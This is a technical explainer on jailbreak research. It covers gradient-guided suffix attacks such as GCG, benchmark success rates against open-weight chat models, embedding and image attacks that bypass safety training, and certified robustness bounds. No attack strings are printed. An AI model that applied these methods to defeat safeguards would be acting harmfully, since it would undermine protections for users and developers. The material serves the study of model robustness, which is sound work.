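A few papers have compared these first-order estimates with the true changes in loss, mostly in other settings. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) used swaps to alter training data for a small classifier of film reviews. The estimates always had the right sign but were far too small. In two cases with a trained classifier, the predicted changes were −0.0012 and −0.0379, while the true changes were about −0.37 and −0.42. So the effect of swapping in a nearby token can exceed the first-order limit. If curvature adds to the effect, the loss can fall by hundreds of times the predicted amount.

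Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried to reduce the error by averaging the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one. For the loss z + z² in the example, the slopes at 0, −0.2 and −2 are 1, 0.6 and −3, which average about −0.47. With this slope, −2 gets the worst score of the three instead of the best. The averaged slope also no longer predicts the small improvement at −0.2, because averaging gives up some accuracy nearby for a better estimate across the whole range.

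Jones and colleagues tested averaging by searching for prompts that make GPT-2 produce particular three-token phrases. Among phrases that at least one method produced, averaging succeeded in 58% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 29%. They conjecture that averaging helps because "first-order approximations degrade with distance", or simply because it reduces noise.

Cardoso and colleagues examined GCG's estimate in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They were looking for text that strongly activates particular features inside the model, not for jailbreaks. Among the tokens GCG shortlisted, those with the best scores were hardly more likely than the others to bring any improvement, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large improvements. When they tried tokens to which the model assigned high probability, Cardoso and colleagues found many improvements that the estimate had missed.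 The most underrated tokens were largely punctuation and formatting. Among random tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better scores did better on average, so the estimate is informative but very noisy. The study didn't relate the errors to embedding distance, so we can't tell how much of the noise comes from long jumps.

A linear estimate may be especially inaccurate at the embedding layer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear estimates to predict the effects of changing a Llama model's hidden states at seven layers, from the third to the twenty-seventh. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81 overall, and the significant errors occurred only in the earliest layers. One plausible reason is that an earlier change passes through more layers before it reaches the output, and each layer can make its effect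 less linear. A token swap changes the embeddings, so its effect passes through even more layers than the changes tested in the paper.

GCG may not even need the gradient. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) got better results with a search that didn't use it. GCG's success may therefore depend more on the exact check with the full model than on the gradient estimate.

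### Results in 2023

To test the method, Zou and colleagues created AdvBench, a benchmark with two parts of 500 items each. In the first, the attacker has to make the model output an exact harmful string. The strings average 16 tokens. In the second, the model receives a harmful instruction, and any reasonable attempt to carry it out counts as a success. The first part is the cleaner test of a search method because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

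They ran GCG on the first 100 items of each part, with full access to two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna's developers had trained it on outputs from ChatGPT.

| Attack success rate | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, GCG | 88% | 57% |
| Exact strings, AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| Harmful instructions, GCG | 99% | 56% |
| Harmful instructions, AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |

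Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the exact strings. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was much smaller for instructions than for strings. A string fails if a single token is wrong, so producing one requires much finer control than producing an affirmative opening. AutoPrompt was already almost good enough to get compliance from Vicuna, and the bigger change was in what Zou and colleagues used the method for.

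### How well do newer models resist?

Two later studies ran standard GCG on AdvBench instructions and had a language model judge the answers. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested three models of very different sizes. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested five models with about 7 billion weights each. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

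| Model | Attack success rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | Tan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | Tan and colleagues |

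GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the newest and largest of these models and resisted the attack best. The attack succeeded more often, at 12.3%, on a separate set of harmful programming requests. Tan and colleagues conclude that the attack gets weaker as models get bigger. But their three models come from three developers with different safety training, and success rates in the other study range from 11% to 94% across five models of almost the same size. Age doesn't explain the pattern either, since the version of Mistral-7B in the table is newer than Llama-2-7B and much easier to break.

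The rates also depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates for Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%. In its own tests on Gemma and Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded about as often as the plain request. Tan and colleagues used a small search to save computation, which probably lowered all three of their rates. Neither study covers the leading commercial systems, whose weights are secret.

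A low success rate can mean that few suffixes work or that the search is bad at finding them. Chen and colleagues stress in their work on worst-case robustness that a failed attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, since the search may have missed inputs that work. This may apply to Tan and colleagues' result, since they think larger models have a more complex loss, with more places for the search to get stuck. If they are right, GPT-OSS-20B's 4% success rate partly reflects how poorly a gradient at one token predicts the loss at another, and a better search might find suffixes that GCG missed.

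## Why is it easier to attack embedding vectors than tokens?

Shortly before Zou and colleagues published GCG, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks through text and through images. Automatic text attacks on safety-trained chat models mostly failed, while image attacks worked every time.

For the text attacks, they picked toxic phrases of one to three tokens and searched for up to 30 tokens of input that would make a model produce them. The chat format made this harder than in earlier work because a fixed marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the attacker can't choose the tokens just before the output. They tested ARCA, a search by Jones and colleagues that averages gradients over several tokens, and GBDA, which searches over mixtures of tokens.

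| Model | ARCA, text before the question | ARCA, text after it | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it is likely to continue "The first name [Barack" with a closing bracket. The researchers put every possible short string in front of snippets from Wikipedia, or a million random strings when there were too many to try them all, and recorded which unusual continuations appeared. They then tested whether each attack could produce a continuation that had a probability of about one in a million and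 that this brute-force search had shown to be possible.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even when the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the brute-force search, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The tests used GPT-2 and harmless words because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, but GPT-2 was also the easiest of the three models to attack. Because the attacks failed in most cases known to have a solution, a failed attack on Vicuna is poor evidence that no solution exists.

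The image attacks used models that take pictures as well as text as input. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors of the same size as token embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the text's vectors. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model produced the toxic phrase. This worked every time on all four models they tried. They set no real limit on how much the image could change, but small changes were enough.

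One of the systems, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the same safety training that had withstood nearly all the text attacks failed completely once an attacker could influence the vectors. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break such models too, and GCG soon did.

### Small steps and long jumps

A language model converts every text into a sequence of embedding vectors, so an attacker who can set the vectors directly can reproduce any text with the same number of tokens, and can also use vectors that match no token. The best vectors are therefore at least as good for the attacker as the best tokens.

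Adversarial vectors are also easier to find than adversarial tokens. A step straight downhill is certain to lower the loss if it is shorter than 2|g|/M, the limit derived earlier from the gradient's length and the curvature. An attacker who controls the vectors can always take a step that short, recalculate the gradient and take another. An attacker who can only change the text must move at least as far as the nearest other token, which may be farther than the limit.

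The earlier example with a single coordinate shows both advantages. The loss is z + z², the current token is at 0 and the other tokens are at −0.2 and −2. A text attacker's best choice is the token at −0.2, where the loss is −0.16. An attacker who can choose any z can follow the slope all the way to −0.5, where the loss is −0.25.

### Two routes from vectors back to text

The simplest way to convert the result of a search over vectors into text is to replace each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this strongly degraded the result. Rounding to the nearest token after every step is no better if the steps are small. Suppose a search in the three-token vocabulary starts at "ok", at (1, 1), and moves 0.2 towards "okay", at (1, 2). The nearest token to (1, 1.2) is still "ok", so rounding returns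 the search to (1, 1), and the same will happen after the next step.

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, avoids this by keeping the unrounded vector in memory. At each step, it rounds the vector to the nearest token, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the unrounded vector. In the example, the unrounded vector moves to (1, 1.2), (1, 1.4) and (1, 1.6). The last of these is closer to "okay" than to the original token, so the token changes. However, the gradient may be a poor guide if the rounded and unrounded vectors are far apart, because PEZ calculates it at one and applies it to the other.

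GBDA takes the other route and relaxes the choice of token into probabilities. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position. The model's input is then the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

input vector = π₁w₁ + π₂w₂ + … + π_V w_V

where π_v is the probability of token v and w_v is its embedding. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradients can improve them step by step. The method also adds random noise and a setting called temperature, which at low values pushes each mixture towards a single token. At the end, it draws actual tokens according to the probabilities.

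A mixture of tokens can succeed as an attack even when none of those tokens does so alone. Equal parts of "ok" and "@@" give the vector (3, 2.5), which is 2.5 away from each. If the model complies only close to that point, it refuses when either token is drawn. Rounding to the nearest token wouldn't help either, because that token is "okay", which isn't in the mixture. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts they draw may fail even after a successful search, so they draw repeatedly until one works.

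Both methods do well at the tasks they were designed for. GBDA reduced the accuracy of one news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. On one image dataset, PEZ's eight-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity, compared with 0.707 for a specialised tool that used about 77 tokens.

PEZ and GBDA mostly failed against chat models. Zou and colleagues found that neither method could produce a single exact string. With Vicuna, PEZ succeeded on 11% of harmful instructions and GBDA on 4%, while neither succeeded on any with Llama-2. The methods' original tasks were probably more forgiving, since a picture can be nearly right and a classifier has only a few possible answers.

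### How rounding undoes an attack

We can plot the three tokens on squared paper, with "ok" at (1, 1), "okay" at (1, 2) and "@@" at (5, 4), and we can draw a circle of radius 3 around "ok". As in the first example of discrete robustness, the model refuses inside the circle and complies outside it.

An attacker who controls the vector starts it at "ok" and moves it straight up to (1, 4.1), just outside the circle, where the model complies. To turn the vector into text, the attacker replaces it with the nearest dot, "okay", which is 2.1 units below and well inside the circle, so the model refuses again. The vector could have moved only 0.1 units in that direction before losing its effect, and rounding moved it 21 times as far.

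The third dot, "@@", is outside the circle and would have worked. But it is 4.0 units from the optimised vector, almost twice as far as "okay", so rounding doesn't select it. If an attack fails when its vectors are rounded to tokens, that therefore doesn't prove the model resists text attacks.

The same problem occurs in real models. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding often moves an adversarial vector so far that it loses its effect.

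High dimensions make large rounding errors likely. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and an optimised vector of the same length points in a random direction. As in the earlier estimate for a random gradient, the nearest of 128,000 token embeddings would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the vector. Rounding to that token would move the vector a distance of about 1.36, which is more than its own length. Optimised vectors aren't random, and some may end up closer to a token, but the search doesn't favour vectors that are near tokens.

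Rounding can also undo an attack that moves the embeddings only slightly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, shifted the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in directions that made it worse at six tasks, such as classifying news and writing headlines. They limited the total shift for each text to an L2 distance of 0.1. When they matched each shifted vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity, they got the original token back every time, in all six tasks. The original token's cosine similarity was always at least 0.07 higher than that of the next closest token.

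Shifts of this size can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues applied five kinds of change, four to the embeddings and one to the words themselves. The average score of a model trained on the tasks one after another without any protection fell from 55.2 to 37.5. The two tests used different settings, so we can't be sure that every shifted embedding in the second would still have rounded to its original token. Both tests also measured accuracy, not refusals. But they suggest that small changes to a text's embeddings can make a model fail even when no other text is nearby, as with the earlier model that complied only in a small disc between tokens.

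### Counting what the attacker controls

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposes that vectors are easier to attack than tokens because they let an attacker choose more information. Under this hypothesis, an attack's power depends on the size of the input space the attacker controls compared with the size of the output space. Image classifiers would then be easy to attack because a typical picture has 150,528 colour values, while there might be only 1,000 possible labels.

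Language models make the hypothesis easier to test because a researcher can vary both sides. Fort changed the vectors of the first *a* tokens of a text, immediately after the embedding layer, and tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of *t* tokens. Both the original text and the target sequence were random. The longest sequence that the attack could force half of the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of vectors under attack:

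t_max = κa

The constant κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling one vector.

To predict κ, Fort counts bits. A vector of d numbers, each stored with p bits, gives the attacker dp bits to choose. One output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits to specify, so κ of them take κ log₂V. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for every bit of output, then dp = χκ log₂V, and therefore

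κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. It can't be less than 1, because an attacker can't reach more outputs than there are inputs.

Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model with 70 million weights, uses 512 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number, or 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits per vector. Choosing one of the model's 50,304 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so a vector holds about 524 times as much information as a token. (Fort's paper gives the number of possible vectors as 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently a slip for 2⁸¹⁹².)

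Fort also attacked the model with ordinary tokens, going through the first positions of a 40-token text one by one, trying every token in the vocabulary at each one and keeping the best.

| Pythia-70M | Changing tokens | Changing vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position (κ) | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Positions needed per output token | about 8 | about 1/24 |
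| Bits of input per bit of output (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

If χ were the same for both attacks, the ratio of the two multipliers would equal the ratio of the bits, 15.6 / 8,192, or about 0.0019. The measured ratio is 0.12 / 24.2, or about 0.0050, which is 2.6 times as high. Tokens are therefore about 2.6 times as efficient per bit, although vectors are about 200 times as powerful per position. Predicting a difference that large to within a factor of 2.6 is a good result for such a simple theory.

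Fort suggests two reasons for the remaining gap. The model was trained only on tokens, so it may respond to them more reliably than to arbitrary vectors. The model also probably doesn't use all 16 bits of every number. If only about six bits mattered, the prediction would match the measurement.

Other experiments support the formula, though not perfectly. Controlling half the numbers in each vector had about the same effect as halving the number of vectors. When a single change had to produce a different continuation for each of several texts, the length of each continuation fell in proportion to the number of texts. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, χ stayed between 15 and 25. But κ was lower in the 2.8-billion model (105) than in the 1.4-billion one (128), although the larger model's vectors are wider. In Phi-1, a Microsoft model, χ was 49.

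The attack also worked when the changed vectors were far from the output. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

The token figure is less reliable than the vector figure because it comes from one very small model and a search that never revised a token after choosing it. GCG can do much better. It made Vicuna produce exact strings using prompts that were on average only slightly longer than the strings. Ordinary sentences are more predictable than random tokens, so they should take fewer bits to force, although Fort's first trials with natural text didn't suggest a big difference. A stronger token search would raise the measured ratio and take it further from the prediction, but it couldn't close the gap between tokens and vectors. Since χ is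 at least 1, no search can make a token control more than one arbitrary output token on average, while a single vector in Pythia-70M already controls 24.

We can't infer from Fort's figures how many tokens a jailbreak needs, because a jailbreak doesn't have to dictate exact text. The figures also don't involve distance, since the attacks could change a vector by any amount. Fort leaves attacks of limited size to future work. Those would connect the count of bits to a radius in embedding space.

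### Who can set the vectors?

A person typing into a chatbot can't use any of this directly. As Zou and colleagues point out, public interfaces don't normally accept embeddings.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its input embedding vectors to any values. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) argue that attacks on these vectors need their own threat model. The attacker has the weights, runs the model on private hardware and wants harmful output from that copy. The attack only has to succeed on varied requests, run quickly and leave the model able to write coherent answers. It doesn't have to work on anyone else's system, look like text or stay close to the original input.

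By these standards, embedding attacks are very effective. Schwinn and colleagues added optimised vectors to harmful requests and obtained harmful answers to 100% of them on every model they tested, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two models with extra training, called circuit breaking, intended to help them withstand attacks. This measure favours the attacker, because a request counted as broken if any of 20 checks during the search found a harmful answer. But when Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, it still succeeded on 91.6% with Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 97.5% and 96.25% with the two circuit-breaking models. The answers remained fluent, although the researchers didn't check whether they were correct.

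Rounding these vectors to the nearest tokens again produced no effective text attack. But a model under embedding attack would write jailbreaks in ordinary language, which it otherwise refused to do. With many attempts per request, these jailbreaks worked on 43.6% of new requests.

Embedding attacks add less danger for open-weight models than one might infer from these numbers, because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. In the same study, briefly retraining Llama-2 on harmful examples removed its safeguards for 88.8% of requests. Embedding attacks took less compute and needed no harmful examples, but a model that resisted them perfectly could still have its safeguards removed by retraining.

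Embedding attacks are also useful for testing whether a model retains knowledge it was trained to forget. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered only 3.6% of questions about the books correctly when asked normally, but up to 30.9% under attack, close to the original model's 34.5%. The model still had most of the knowledge, even though ordinary questions hadn't revealed it.

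Image inputs give attackers who can't set the vectors directly partial control over them. A picture with 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each contains about 1.2 million bits, about as much information as 77,000 tokens from Pythia's vocabulary. An attacker can't use all of that, because the image encoder reduces the picture to a limited set of vectors and can't produce every possible vector. The attacks by Carlini and colleagues also relied on gradients through the whole system, which outsiders can't calculate for a commercial model with secret weights.

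The other opening Fort identifies is retrieval, in which a system looks up documents to help it answer. Some designs encode the documents and insert the resulting vectors directly into the model, so whoever controls the retrieval system can choose vectors that match no text. Systems that insert the documents as text don't have this weakness, because the text is still converted into tokens from the model's vocabulary.

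## How can embedding distances be turned into a robustness bound?

Fort's attacks could move a vector any distance, so they don't show how much a small move can reduce a model's safety. Chen and colleagues address that question by measuring how well a model's safety withstands random changes to its weights. They then treat replacing one token with another as a change to the weights whose size is the distance between the two embeddings. The argument is part of their paper on basins, earlier titled *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

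### Basins in the space of weights

We can picture a model as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its billions of weights. A basin is a region around that point in which random changes to the weights barely affect the model's benchmark scores.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that popular open-weight models stayed about as safe as the originals when their weights were randomly changed within a certain neighbourhood, and introduced the term "safety basin" for this region. The models' general abilities, however, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually from there. Chen and colleagues describe basins for abilities too. In their account, pre-training on a huge collection of text creates a basin for basic abilities, and later training creates basins inside it for specific abilities, such as maths, coding and safety. A model outside that first basin loses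 all its abilities. The two papers differ on whether abilities fade gradually or hold steady up to an edge, but both describe a fairly flat region for safety around the trained weights.

To test for a basin, Chen and colleagues add a separate random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.003, about 68% of the weights change by less than 0.003 and about 95% by less than 0.006. They then run the noisy model on a benchmark. To measure the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, they use AdvBench and a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is completely safe. They can't test every possible draw of noise, so they estimate the average score from a sample at a 99% confidence level.

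These changes are small for each weight but large in total. With 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, the noise has an L2 length of about 250 (0.003 × √7,000,000,000). As with images, a model that withstands random noise of that length may still fail after a far shorter change in the worst direction, so flatness along random directions doesn't rule out a jailbreak.

### Why the averaged score changes slowly

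Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee about the worst direction out of measurements in random ones. It does so by replacing a model's output with an average over random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used it for image classifiers. They added many different draws of noise to a picture, ran the classifier on each noisy copy and took the most frequent answer. Chen and colleagues add the noise to the weights instead and average the safety score. If s(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, the smoothed score is

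S(θ) = average of s(θ + noise)

A tiny change to the weights can make the ordinary score s drop sharply, but it changes S only slightly. S(θ) is the average of s over models whose weights are θ plus random noise. If we move θ a distance D that is small compared with σ, we average over nearly the same models in nearly the same proportions. When D is a tenth of σ, the two distributions overlap by 96%, so S can't change by more than 0.04, however much s varies between individual models. This holds for any direction and any number of weights.

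The exact limit requires the function Φ(z), which is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Similarly, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

Suppose that every noisy model is either safe or unsafe, that 90% of them are safe, and that we know nothing else. How much could a move of length D reduce this share? Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case a flat wall at right angles to the move separates all the safe models from all the unsafe ones. Because 90% of the cloud lies on the safe side, the wall must be 1.28σ from the centre. Moving the centre towards the wall by D leaves it 1.28 − D/σ standard deviations away, and the safe share falls to Φ(1.28 − D/σ). No other arrangement with the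 same 90% gives a lower share. For a starting share of p,

smoothed score after the move ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

The right-hand side is above one half as long as D is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues prove their result for classifiers, which choose one answer from a list, but they point to a more general version for any function with values between 0 and 1, so it also applies to an average safety score.

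The proof uses no information about how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. Without more information, however, nobody can prove a larger radius, because Cohen and colleagues show that for every move longer than the radius, some classifier fits the measured probabilities but changes its smoothed answer. The radius is also much shorter than the noise used to certify it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used σ = 0.25 and certified the correct answer for 49% of images against every change with an L2 length below 0.5. At the image size that Fort used, with 150,528 colour values, noise at that level has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius.

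Smoothing over weights also predates the work on basins. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, used it to protect watermarks, hidden marks that let a model's owner recognise a copy. They guarantee that nobody can remove the watermark without changing the weights by more than a certain L2 distance. Somebody who steals a model can edit its weights, so the guarantee applies directly to that attack. A chatbot user can't edit the weights, so Chen and colleagues need one more step to connect the weights with the text.

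### A new token as a new column

Suppose an attacker replaces "ok" with "@@" in a message that uses the three-token vocabulary. The first layer then produces (5, 4) instead of (1, 1). We would get the same vector if we kept the original message and replaced the "ok" column of the embedding matrix W with the "@@" column.

| | Column for "ok" | Column for "okay" | Column for "@@" |
|---|---|---|---|
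| Original W | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) |
| Altered W | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) |

The later layers receive only the vectors, so the original model given "@@" and the altered model given "ok" produce the same next-token probabilities.

In general, if token i has the one-hot vector e_i and the embedding w_i, and the attacker replaces it with token i′, then

(W + Δ)e_i = w_i′, where Δ = (w_i′ − w_i)e_iᵀ

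Δ is a matrix with w_i′ − w_i in column i and zeros everywhere else. Its L2 length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |w_i′ − w_i|, the distance between the two embeddings. Replacing "ok" with "@@" therefore changes the model's weights by an L2 distance of 5.

Changing a column affects every occurrence of its token, so this works only if the attacker replaces the token everywhere, including in the model's own answer, which the model embeds with the same W. If the answer contains "ok", the altered model embeds it as "@@", and the two cases can produce different outputs. The argument also requires separate input and output matrices. In a tied model, overwriting the column also changes how likely the model is to write "ok".

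When the attacker replaces k different tokens, k columns change. The squared distances add up, and the total move is

D = √(|w₁′ − w₁|² + |w₂′ − w₂|² + … + |w_k′ − w_k|²)

where w₁ to w_k are the old embeddings and w₁′ to w_k′ the new ones. If the attacker changes "ok" to "okay" and "okay" to "@@" at the same time, the squared distances are 1 and 20, so D = √21, or about 4.6.

Repeating a substitution adds nothing to this measure. Replacing "ok" with "@@" at twenty positions changes the input vectors by a total of about 22.4, but it changes the weights by only 5, because all twenty positions use the same column. Replacing twenty different tokens, each by a distance of 5, changes the weights by about 22.4.

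### The bound in numbers

Putting the pieces together gives Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.5. If the smoothed safety score is p on the original text, then after the replacements it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the certified radius is 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038. Chen and colleagues use this value of σ in the main text, but their appendix gives σ = 0.03 for the same experiments, which would make the radius about 0.038. One of the two values is presumably a misprint, and 0.003 appears more often.

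| D if σ = 0.003 | D if σ = 0.03 | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 0.00384 | 0.0384 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Both distances are short. Even the closest two tokens in BERT-tiny are at least 0.030 apart, although distances in one model are a poor guide to those in another. The radius also has to cover all of the attacker's replacements together. If twenty different tokens each move by the same amount, σ = 0.003 allows each of them to move only about 0.0009.

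The low numbers at the bottom of the table mean that the proof no longer rules out unsafe behavior at those distances, not that the model becomes unsafe there. If the boundary between a model's safe and unsafe versions isn't in the worst possible place, the model could keep its score of 0.9 after a much longer move.

Whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold depends on what the score measures. For a single request, a smoothed score above 0.5 means that most noisy copies of the model respond safely. If the score is an average over AdvBench, the model could comply with nearly half of the harmful requests and still pass, and few developers would call that safe. Keeping the average above 0.8 would reduce the permitted distance to about 0.0013 with σ = 0.003. An average can also hide individual failures, since always complying with one request in 500 lowers it by only 0.002.

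A higher p enlarges the radius only a little. With σ = 0.003, the radius is about 0.0070 for p = 0.99 and 0.0093 for p = 0.999. Establishing a high p also takes many trials. If each trial draws new noise and the model responds safely every time, 100 trials are enough to show with 99% confidence that p is at least 0.955, which gives a radius of 0.0051. Raising the radius to 0.0099 takes about 10,000 trials without a failure.

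For a fixed p, the radius grows in direct proportion to σ, but p also depends on σ. Outside the basin the score collapses, and once p falls to one half the radius is zero. The width of the basin therefore limits the radius, which is why Chen and colleagues connect basins with robustness to input changes. If training made a model's basin ten times wider without lowering p, the certified distance between tokens would also be ten times larger.

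The inequality is a theorem, but it concerns the smoothed model, whereas users talk to a model without noise in its weights.

### Where the argument comes from

Researchers had connected changes in weights with changes in input well before this. *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) argued that a network's output is stable under noise in its input if it is stable under noise in the first layer's weights. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents the same idea for a linear layer, which turns an input x into Wx. Changing the input by δ gives Wx + Wδ, while changing the weights by Δ gives Wx + Δx. In both cases, the next layer receives Wx plus a disturbance. If training teaches the later layers to tolerate one kind of disturbance, they may also tolerate the other.

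Zhang and colleagues use this to explain a side effect of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. SAM never alters the training examples, yet it made image classifiers harder to fool. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported the effect, and the 2024 paper gives these figures:

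| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training (L2) | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM gives some protection, but less than half as much as adversarial training, which trains on attacks directly. Using a simplified model of a classifier, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much SAM must change the weights to get the same benefit as a given change to the input in adversarial training. When their parameter η is 0.1, changing the weights by 0.1 gives only as much benefit as changing the input by about 0.0007. They acknowledge that the calculation doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers.

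In most layers, changes to the weights correspond only loosely to changes in the input. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one reason. A single change to the weights must be large to have the same effect as pushing two very similar inputs in different directions, so the resulting bound becomes "almost vacuous". One-hot vectors avoid this problem because they are all at right angles to one another. A change to the weights can therefore move "ok" without moving "okay", even if their embeddings are close. Each one-hot vector also has length 1, so the size of the change to W exactly equals the distance between the embeddings. The correspondence that Zhang and colleagues offer as an intuition for a layer in the middle of a network is therefore exact at the embedding layer.

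The papers share authors as well as ideas. Zeming Wei worked on both SAM papers and the basin paper, and Huanran Chen, the basin paper's first author, also worked on the 2024 SAM paper.

Chen and colleagues cite two papers on jailbreaks for the geometry of the embedding layer, but neither measures the distances between embeddings. Zou and colleagues instead provide the one-hot gradient that GCG uses.

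The other paper, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has even less to do with distance. Its attack puts examples of a model complying with other harmful requests before the real one. Its theory treats the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text and calculates how many examples are enough to make the harmful source dominate. The calculation uses a gap, also written Δ, but this gap measures how much the two sources differ on the same answer and doesn't involve the embedding matrix. The step from embedding distance to safety is therefore Chen and colleagues' own, and neither jailbreak paper tests it.

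## Does the bound cover real adversarial suffixes?

Chen and colleagues' bound almost certainly doesn't cover the suffixes that GCG finds. The distances are too large, the theorem covers only replacing tokens while a suffix adds them, and the guarantee applies to a model with noise in its weights. Some of these problems can be fixed, but the fixes don't make the radius large enough.

### The radius is shorter than the gaps between tokens

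With σ = 0.003 and a starting score of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.0038. The closest pair of tokens in BERT-tiny is at least 8 times that distance apart, and half of the model's tokens have no neighbour within 0.106, which is about 28 times the radius.

A suffix makes this worse because the radius has to cover the combined change to all its tokens. If twenty tokens are replaced and each embedding moves the same distance, that distance has to be less than 0.0009. Twenty replacements at a distance of 0.106 each give a combined distance of √20 × 0.106, or 0.47, which is more than 120 times the radius. If the correct σ is the 0.03 in the appendix, all these ratios shrink by a factor of ten, but the twenty replacements still fall outside the radius.

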